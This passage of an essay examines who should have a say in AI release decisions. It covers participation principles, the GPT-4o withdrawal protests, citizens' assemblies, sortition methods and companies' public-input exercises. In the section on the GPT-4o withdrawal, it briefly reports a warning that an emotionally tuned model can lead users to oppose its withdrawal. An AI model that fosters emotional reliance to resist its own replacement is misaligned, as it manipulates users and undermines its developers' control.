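Lagerspetz replies that people turned to the principle to find out where to draw a boundary, and Goodin's version doesn't have one. It doesn't identify a second-best option either. If the whole world can't vote, it doesn't follow that a whole country should, since the reasons against a worldwide vote may also count against a national one. A large unaffected group can also outvote the people a decision affects. If a million unaffected people vote on a decision that affects a thousand, Goodin expects the million to vote more or less at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz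 finds this unrealistic because people often vote out of prejudice or for trivial reasons.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to an authority's commands need a say in its decisions. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that women who had the right to mount the scaffold should also have the right to enter the legislature. The principle works fairly well for states, because it is usually clear who has to obey their laws, but badly for AI developers. A developer can give orders to its staff and set terms for its customers, but it has no authority over a patient whose hospital an attacker shuts down. The principle would therefore give a say to customers but not to the patient, even though only the customers can cancel.

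*Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) rejects both principles as general rules. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by the refusal, but he doesn't get a vote on whom the other person marries. Pupils are subject to their teacher's authority, but they don't set the exam. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, which includes whose interests they must consider. People affected by a decision are often entitled to have their interests considered, but only sometimes to a vote.

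For releases, the all-affected principle seems best used as a "tripwire" that prompts further investigation, a modest use that Fung and Gray mention. The principle is good at identifying people who have a complaint. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest three conditions for judging when a complaint justifies a share of the power: the decision harms or benefits third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Their examples of such decisions include setting the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.

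### Excluded defenders, victims of misuse and attached users

Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview affected a small bank that was left out, because as a partner it could have repaired its systems sooner. A narrow causal reading wrongly treats the bank as unaffected because it lost nothing that it had before. Goodin's reading includes the bank, but also every other organisation that Anthropic might have chosen. The all-subjected principle gives the worst answer, since the partners would get a say because they accepted Anthropic's terms, while the bank would not. The bank can reasonably ask for influence over the rules for choosing partners. It has a much weaker claim to vote on its own application, just as candidates for a university job don't vote on the appointment.

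The victims of misused open weights are harder to include because nobody knows who they will be. Someone who loses her savings next year to fraudsters using a downloaded model has no relationship with the developer and no way to opt out. Before the release she is just a member of the public, so only people who represent the public in general can speak for her. Others would benefit from the same release, such as a researcher who can't afford commercial access. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to take part. That would include the fraud victim, but it would include the researcher only if withholding the weights counts as harming her, which supporters and opponents of open weights disagree about.

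Users can also lose something when a company withdraws a model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it remained the default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 and most users lost access. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it went ahead, although software developers could still use some older versions.

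Two researchers coded 1,482 posts from the first protest for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Users also objected to losing the choice, which one called "a basic right". OpenAI defended the final withdrawal by saying that its newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. The total also seems to include free users, although OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

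Valentini describes a grievance that fits these users better than either principle does. As an Italian living in Britain, she had no vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. She thinks residents like her had a special complaint because they had moved there on terms that Britain then changed. A writer who has built her working methods around GPT-4o could make a similar complaint. The writer would also face the reply Valentini anticipates, that the original terms had always allowed the change.

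OpenAI had also listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that happened here, the protests are poor evidence that the model was good for the protesters. They are still a reason to listen to the protesters, since OpenAI designed the model and chose how to withdraw it. Attached users seem to have a good claim to advance notice, a hearing and help moving their work. Their claim to keep the model is weaker, especially if it was harming some of them.

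### Whom each kind of participant leaves out

A company can't invite the whole affected public. It can ask its users, deal with organised groups or draw a random sample of citizens, but each method will miss some important people.

Users are the easiest people to reach and know how the model behaves in practice, but asking only them leaves out people who are harmed by the model and never use it. Users may also like AI more than other people do. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) mentions polling in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. The users who speak up are an even smaller group. Lai's study covered only posts in English, which came from just 381 accounts.

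Organised groups, such as trade unions, hospital associations and consumer organisations, can hire experts and remember a company's past promises. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, say the public must be able to organise in order to challenge a company's decisions. But organising takes time and money, so these groups tend to leave out people who have neither. They also tend to leave out people who don't yet know that they share a problem. Many of GPT-4o's users probably discovered that they had a common cause only when OpenAI withdrew the model.

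A random sample can include people who would never join a campaign. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) argues that this gives the sample a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than a group of volunteers has. But a random sample can easily miss small groups. If one person in a thousand relies on a particular model, a random panel of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. It also leaves out everyone outside the sampled population, which is often limited to a single country. Cohen and Suzor add that participants often know too little about absent people's situations to judge for them.

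Seger and colleagues describe a sensible combination in which volunteers and organised groups contribute evidence and a representative panel makes the recommendation. Small groups would at least be heard, though the panel could still ignore them. Another option is to give people more votes when they have more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss this in *The All Affected Principle* as a general question about democracy. For an AI release, somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

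### Arnstein's ladder

People can take part in a process without gaining any power over its result. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) made this point about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, which she had helped to run as a federal adviser. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and arranged it on a ladder of eight rungs.

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs non-participation. In *manipulation*, officials appoint residents to advisory committees to win their support. In *therapy*, they treat complaints as if the fault lay with the people complaining. Her example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them both home. A local agency offered him childcare sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

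The next three rungs are forms of tokenism. *Informing* means telling people about a decision without giving them a way to respond, and *consultation* means asking for their views without any assurance that these will count. In *placation*, a few hand-picked residents join a board whose established members can outvote them, or a committee can advise freely while officials keep the right to decide.

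Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. In a *partnership*, they negotiate with officials. With *delegated power*, they hold most of the seats or the main authority over a plan, and under *citizen control* they run the programme themselves.

OpenAI's January 2026 announcement was mostly on the informing rung, though the company said earlier feedback had shaped its newer models. A company that treated its users' attachment purely as a disorder would be on the therapy rung, even if some of them needed help.

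Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might have 150 rungs, and that residents differ among themselves in what they want, as do officials. The ladder is also harder to apply to AI. The residents of a poor neighbourhood were the main people affected by its housing programme, so giving them control made sense. The members of a panel aren't the main people affected by a model used all over the world, so citizen control, the ladder's top rung, isn't obviously best for release decisions.

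### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues designed a scale for AI, modelled partly on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. It measures, from L0 to L5, how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The table applies it to a company deciding when to give the general public access to a model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Level | What the company hands over | What happens to the release |
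|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company picks the date. |
| L1 | Advice | The company asks a panel a question of its own choosing, interprets the answer and picks the date. |
| L2 | A complete decision, subject to veto | The panel decides that hospitals must first have 90 days to install fixes. The company waits, unless it vetoes or amends the decision under rules it fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | A binding decision | The company has to wait the 90 days, unless this proves legally or technically impossible. |
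| L4 | The choice of whether to ask | A panel with binding power meets automatically whenever a model passes a certain score on a hacking test. |
| L5 | Control of the system itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide which models require a panel and how panels work. |

The step from L3 to L4 may matter more than the step from L2 to L3, which looks the largest, because up to L3 the company still decides whether to hold a process at all. It could accept one binding decision about an easy release and never call another panel. How much power L2 gives the public depends on the grounds on which the company can veto a decision. If "commercial necessity" is sufficient, the company has given up almost no power.

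Ovadya and colleagues mention the release of a new model as a decision an organisation might place at L2. This seems a reasonable first aim, particularly if the company could use its veto only to delay a release, not to hurry one. If a late test revealed a danger, the company could then still stop a launch the panel had approved.

The levels measure how much power has moved, not how good the process is. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on Meta's decisions about individual posts, although Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. They warn that moving up the scale can be risky when participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the organisation may have to carry out a bad decision. An honest advisory panel and a rigged one could both be at L1, whereas Arnstein would put them on different rungs.

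The levels also don't determine which decisions to share. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public or other stakeholders have a legitimate interest in decisions throughout a model's development. But it leaves open who exactly the stakeholders are and how to weigh their interests against one another.

### Wide access and public control

AI companies often say that they are "democratising AI". Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of this phrase. Democratising *use* makes AI available to more people, democratising *development* lets more people build or alter it, and democratising *profits* spreads the money AI earns more widely. Democratising *governance* gives more people influence over decisions about the other three, including who should have access.

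A company can widen access while keeping the public out of the decision. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that he was defending open release and did not explain who should decide on it. If most people had wanted restrictions, Stability AI, which was also unelected, would have permanently overridden them by publishing the weights.

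GPT-4o raises the same conflict. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model before it disappeared. If OpenAI had published the weights, these users could have kept the original, but neither OpenAI nor any public body could then have withdrawn it, even if it had turned out to be seriously harmful.

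Restricting access to an AI model doesn't have to restrict who benefits from it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that relatively few people need to use and that could also be used to design poisons. Even if only selected researchers could run the tool, everyone could have the resulting medicines. But restrictions only work if the company can enforce them. In 2023 Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers and others it had vetted, and somebody leaked them about a week later.

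Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because wide access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. This is persuasive for dangerous models, but a majority can also be too cautious with a tool that matters a great deal to a few people. A public body that controls access would need to hear from those few people before refusing access.

### Participation-washing

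Participation-washing means using public input to make a decision look shared when the input could not have changed it. The test is whether any realistic answer from participants would have led the company to decide differently. A company can fail this test without knowing what people will say, because it may already have decided to ignore them.

In two of Arnstein's examples, officials only consulted residents, but in one of them the consultation changed the plan. In New Haven, officials wrote a funding proposal without the residents and then held a large meeting where they called for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking "who favors motherhood". In Denver, planners thought that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their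 pay cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A commentary on AI policy in Stuff (2026) goes too far when it calls public moral judgement without political power "performative", although the Denver planners could have ignored what they heard.

Cohen and Suzor warn that firms may keep contentious subjects off the agenda, intentionally or not, so a company should make clear which outcome the public could change.

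Outsiders usually can't tell what a company would have done if people had answered differently, so they can't tell whether a panel that approved a launch had any power. The company could provide better evidence by publishing, before it consults people, which options are still open and what response would lead it to choose each one. Afterwards, it could list the recommendations it rejected and explain why. If it held ten consultations and never changed a plan, it would be hard to believe that it had been open to persuasion.

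People can also change a decision without being invited to take part, as GPT-4o's users did when they got the model back in August 2025. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic control of AI requires a way for the public to raise problems collectively after deployment. But GPT-4o's users had leverage as paying customers, which victims of misuse lack.

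## Citizens' assemblies and other lay panels on technology

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror a population. They learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. *Citizens' Assemblies* (Wichowsky, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Greece. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running assemblies. An AI company or a government could commission one, but someone could bias the result at each step.

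A recent assembly on AI shows the steps, although its subject was smaller than a release decision. In 2025 journalists reported that officials in Everett, a city in Snohomish County, Washington, were using ChatGPT for many tasks. The reports prompted county leaders to ask residents how the county itself should use AI. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) follows the assembly, which the non-profit Civic Genius ran over three weekends in May and June 2026.

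### Framing the question

The sponsor, the body that commissions the assembly, normally sets the question. In Snohomish County, the question was how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient", according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. This presupposed that the county would use AI. One member, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to stop that and learned that this was "completely not an option". Another, Jessica Rhodes, complained that organisers kept moving members on when members raised AI's harm to the environment. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that members had to stay on the question that the council wanted answered. That is reasonable up to a point, since a council can't do much with advice on a different question, but any sponsor could use the same reply to keep out an unwelcome subject.

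An AI company that asked an assembly what safeguards a model should have at launch would already have decided to launch it, so members would need the right to say that it should not be launched. The company could also ask about general rules instead of a single product. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could likewise decide beforehand what kind of danger would justify withdrawing a model, so that the company could act within hours.

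### Selection by lot

If organisers draw 40 people at random from a population in which 5% belong to a minority, they can expect two members of that group on average. But each draw has a 95% chance of missing the group, so the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. The chance of getting exactly one member is about 27%, so about two panels in five would have one or none. A panel of 100 would leave the group out less than 1% of the time, but it would cost more and make discussion harder.

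Organisers can't select a panel purely by chance, because most people decline. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. According to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then chose 40 people to match the county's mix of age, gender, race and geography.

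University graduates are more likely than other people to volunteer, so organisers use quotas to correct the balance. These quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. For example, 400 people might volunteer for 40 seats, 300 of them with degrees, although only half the population has one. If everyone had the same 10% chance, the panel would have about 30 graduates. With quotas of 20 graduates and 20 others, each non-graduate has a 20% chance and each graduate just under 7%. Organisers have to give up either a panel that matches the population or equal chances, and many political theorists regard equal chances as one of the main attractions of choosing by lot.

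Meeting six or seven quotas at once is harder. Older software added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead builds up a set of whole panels that meet every quota and assigns each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to raise the lowest chance that any volunteer has as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It then uses them to draw one panel at random.

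Flanigan and colleagues tested both methods on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4%. The older method gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave 2.6%. Even with LEXIMIN, the quotas meant that the lowest chance in each of the ten assemblies was only between 26% and 65% of an equal one.

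LEXIMIN draws from only a small number of panels, so certain people may nearly always or never serve together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose choosing with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. This amounts to drawing 40 names, checking them against the quotas and starting again until a draw passes, which is easy to explain to a suspicious public. Their faster version worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems, though it made individual chances less equal than LEXIMIN does. Volunteers might also lie about themselves to get into a group with few volunteers. Capping the highest chances of selection gives them less reason to lie, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that a method that only does this often leaves many people with no chance at all.

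Organisers can influence the result more simply, by choosing which traits get a quota. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) compared ways of drawing 40-person panels from a pool of 1,151. Adding a quota for people's level of concern about climate change cut the average mismatch between panel and pool by about 62% compared with a plain random draw. An assembly on an AI release would probably need a similar quota for attitudes to AI, because people who dislike a company's products may ignore its invitation. If the company left that quota out, it could get a panel that was representative in age and income but much too favourable to the company.

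A carefully balanced panel can become unrepresentative when people don't turn up. Of the 40 people chosen in Snohomish County, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part to the end. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* nevertheless describes 40 residents deliberating. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) examined 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that dropout rates differed between groups. Paying people helps, but Snohomish members received $500 for about 40 hours, less than the state's minimum wage.

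Organisers can at least make the draw hard to rig by preparing a numbered list of balanced panels and having a lottery machine pick one in public. For an assembly in Montrose, Colorado, the group Unify America prepared 1,000 panels of 64 people, each panel balanced on six traits, according to New America's *Comparing Citizens’ Assemblies across the United States*.

### Evidence and deliberation

Members next hear from experts and question them, so whoever chooses the speakers has a lot of influence. The speakers in Snohomish County included university researchers, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and Al Hleileh, who runs a government procurement company called Civic Marketplace. Hleileh said residents wanted to know what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, and whether they would find out that an algorithm had influenced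 a decision about a permit. His company sponsored the article that reports this, so his praise for the assembly calls for some caution. The questions are still good ones, and people can ask them without understanding how a model works.

France tried to separate the sponsor from the evidence in its Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people met in 2019 and 2020. According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, a governance committee set the agenda and three guarantors checked that the process was impartial. But the government still had indirect influence over who ran the convention, because the prime minister named the committee's two chairs, who then chose 13 other members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two more seats rotated among the citizens.

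An AI company would have even more influence, since its staff know the model best and profit from its release. It could let its critics name half of the speakers. Panel members should also be able to call other witnesses and recall anyone who hadn't answered properly, preferably with an opponent present.

Members mostly talk in small groups. Civic Genius planned for five tables of eight and moved people between them. It had people talk in pairs first because some weren't ready to speak in front of everyone. Facilitators decide when a conversation is off topic, and confident members can dominate the drafting of proposals. Youngblood was encouraged that separate tables came up with similar ideas, which suggested to her that the ideas would have broad appeal. But all the tables had heard the same speakers, which may explain some of the agreement.

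A few members described changing their minds. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, had expected to help the county get the most out of AI but began to think more about its social effects. Moralez came to understand better why other people used it. Judging how typical they were would require comparing all members' views before and after the panel.

### The vote and the sponsor's reply

Each recommendation in Snohomish County needed the support of more than 80% of the members, or 24 votes if all 29 voted. Members voted anonymously but could see the count in real time, which might have influenced those who voted last. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Among other things, the approved proposals would require the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to audit its systems, and to have an employee check any decision an algorithm makes against a resident. Members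 also called for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff.

With a high threshold, the council knows that any proposal that passes has wide support, but the threshold favours proposals that few people could object to. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution. Members were divided on whether the county could replace employees with AI, though it might have needed their advice more on that question.

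The sponsor could use the voting threshold to fix the outcome of a release decision. On a panel of 29, six people could block a launch if approval needed more than 80% of the vote, or force it through if delay needed more than 80%. Members should therefore know, before they hear any evidence, what will happen if they fail to agree.

The sponsor then replies to the recommendations. Council member Jared Mead expected that the council could not adopt them all, but said he would be disappointed if it filed them away. In July the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this doesn't commit it to any of the 35 proposals.

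A stronger promise to act on an assembly's proposals may not be kept either. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", and six legal experts helped the citizens turn them into draft law. He rejected three of the 149 proposals as soon as he received them, and his government weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Ireland, by contrast, recommendations on same-sex marriage and abortion went to referendums, and voters approved both changes. A referendum also gives a vote to the people the lottery did not select, but a company could not hold one.

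### Four earlier decisions about technology

Governments consulted laypeople on new technologies long before AI. In four of the best-known cases, the organisers didn't choose participants by lot in the modern way, so they are evidence about lay involvement in general.

In 1976 Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had debated the dangers among themselves at the Asilomar conference the year before, but the mayor of Cambridge argued that residents should also have a say. The city paused the riskier experiments and appointed eight residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, a doctor and an engineer, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

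The board met twice a week that autumn, questioned scientists on both sides and held public debates between them. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, it worked under the threat of a complete ban if it couldn't agree on rules that the city council would accept. The board recommended letting the research go ahead, but with a local biohazards committee and regular inspections that the federal guidelines did not require. The council made these rules law in February 1977. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The rules didn't drive the industry away, though the two universities might have attracted it anyway.

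Denmark made lay panels a regular part of its politics. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, held consensus conferences of about 10 to 16 people. Volunteers applied, usually after seeing an advertisement, and the board picked a mixed group. The panel spent two preparatory weekends learning about the subject and writing its own questions, which gave it more control over the agenda than members had in Snohomish County. It then questioned experts in public for a day or two and wrote a report. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but could not change the panel's opinions.

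After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament declined to fund research on genetically modified animals under a new national programme. A 1989 panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food, and parliament allowed it only for dried spices. The panels' advice was never binding, and many later conferences had less visible effects. The board continued as a private foundation after parliament stopped funding it at the end of 2011.

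Britain's *GM Nation?* debate in 2003 was much larger. The government wanted to know what people thought about growing genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board organised about 675 meetings, which drew some 20,000 people, and received nearly 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said GM crops should never be grown in Britain. But anyone could take part, and opponents had more reason to. In a separate survey that year, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% took neither side. The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people from a range of backgrounds to meet in small groups. They started out less hostile than the volunteers and became more worried as they learned more.

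The results of the government's farm trials came out only after the debate, so participants lacked some of the most important evidence. In March 2004 ministers refused to ban all GM crops. They rejected the beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in the trials and approved one type of maize with conditions. The manufacturer soon abandoned the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate may have made ministers more cautious, but the farm trials explain their decisions better.

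In 2012 and 2013 Britain's fertility regulator consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses part of a donor's egg to avoid passing on a serious inherited disease. The resulting child has a small amount of DNA from a third person. The regulator held two-part workshops with about 90 people in three cities, surveyed nearly 1,000 more, talked to patients, held public meetings and invited anyone to fill in a questionnaire. It told ministers it had found broad support. Critics pointed out that opponents outnumbered supporters among the roughly 1,800 replies to the open questionnaire. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025.

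The laypeople in Cambridge had the clearest influence, because the research couldn't proceed until the city had dealt with their advice. They changed the conditions for the research but didn't stop it. The first Danish panels affected what parliament funded or allowed. The mitochondrial consultation probably made it easier for Parliament to approve something the government was already considering, but it's hard to show that Parliament would otherwise have refused. *GM Nation?* perhaps changed the least, although it involved by far the most people.

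In both British cases, people who came forward on their own were more hostile to the technology than people the organisers recruited. A sponsor that collects both kinds of answer can emphasise whichever it prefers, so it should say in advance which it will give more weight. An AI company that consults only its own customers might well get answers biased in the technology's favour.

### Landemore and Tang's global proposals

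The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want to involve people from around the world. With Andrew Sorota, they made an early case for selection by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was being set up to discuss climate change first. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI aims to make community assemblies part of international AI governance.

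In August 2026 Landemore argued in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a full global assembly might take too long. She proposed first consulting people through chatbots, because ChatGPT and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month and Gemini more than 900 million. AI models would ask people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and produce a draft within months. In the second stage, people would debate the draft with one another online and correct it. In the third, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but also face consequences for ignoring.

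Landemore accepts several objections. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, though she answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. This precedent isn't very reassuring, since women in the United States and France waited more than a century for the vote. The models that summarise people's answers are also biased. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, in which some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. It would also be hard to check how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. Several models that argued with each other would leave a record to inspect, but a few companies would still control them all.

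Those companies would also be collecting the public's views on how to regulate them, which is a good reason for an outside body to write the questions and keep the raw answers. General principles would settle few release decisions. People everywhere might agree that AI should never be used to attack a hospital but still disagree about whether Anthropic should have launched Fable 5 in June.

The second proposal concerns the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that agreement among executives isn't enough, because the companies fear one another, as do the American and Chinese governments. They compare the situation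 to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, and each chases a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down together is worth 4 points to each country, racing alone is worth 3, racing each other is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country does better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Good information about the rival could therefore change its decision without a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang think providing that information takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. So they propose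 a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each country would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and no witness could change that. President Donald Trump seems to see the payoffs this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would disagree, because a country that wins the race with an unsafe system may lose along with everyone else. They may be right, but someone would still have to persuade the governments of this, which is not a witness's role.

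It is also unclear how much an assembly would add to verification. Its members couldn't tell for themselves whether a laboratory had secretly trained a larger model, so they too would have to trust the evaluators. They could judge whether the evaluators had been open with them, and they would have no stake in any company. But organisers could hardly recruit people by lot in China without the government's permission, and the US government might distrust anyone recruited with that permission. The Chinese government might be similarly suspicious of American members.

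Governments might ignore the assembly. In five American polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, as Hendrix reports, and the Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. Unlike a poll, an assembly could produce a detailed set of conditions for slowing down that people from many countries had accepted after hearing the arguments against a slowdown. Those conditions would help a government that wanted to act but would put little pressure on one that didn't.

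## What AI companies have asked the public so far

Governments organised most of the panels that have advised on technology. Since 2023 AI companies have also run their own exercises, some with far more participants than any citizens' assembly. The companies have mostly asked people how a chatbot should behave, or what they hope for and fear from AI in general.

### Anthropic's public constitution

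In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that experiments with public input into technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was training its Claude models with constitutional AI, a method in which one model judges which of two responses better fits a written principle, and the model in training learns to prefer that response. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

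For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't balance the sample by race. People could join only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in unfiltered pilots had been confused and wrote off-topic statements. This filter probably excluded many people who paid AI little attention but might still be affected by it. *Collective Constitutional AI* assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but people can have heard of ChatGPT without reading news about AI or discussing it.

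Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275 statements.

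Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, for example, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length.

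This scoring protects a small group from being outvoted by a large one, but it also drops any question that divides the groups. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first. Neither statement passed. The same could easily happen with a launch date. If 70% of one group wanted to wait and 70% of the other wanted to launch, both options would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the company would still have to decide for itself.

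The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, though Anthropic called the difference small. Anthropic also thought that training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles.

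Neither model was a product, but the exercise did affect Claude 3. When Anthropic released it in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights. One added principle is a small result from 1,127 statements, but it is unusually easy to trace.

Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that replaced the original list in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers for their feedback, and Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen people named were Catholic clergy. Having clergy review a draft brings in a different kind of expertise, but it falls far short of consulting the public.

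### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic processes for governing AI behaviour. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* calls these processes innovative. The company suggested questions such as how a chatbot should present disputed views and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and said that the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

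The grant winners recruited their own participants and used very different methods. One team held online dialogues with more than 1,500 Americans about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. It used an AI model to turn the points of agreement into draft guidelines, which experts and the public then revised. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final guidelines, and the process could run in two weeks for about $10,000. In January 2024 OpenAI published lessons from the programme, including that people's views often changed and that it was hard to reach people with poor internet access. It also announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to develop ways of using public input, which was a clearer result of the grants than any change to its models.

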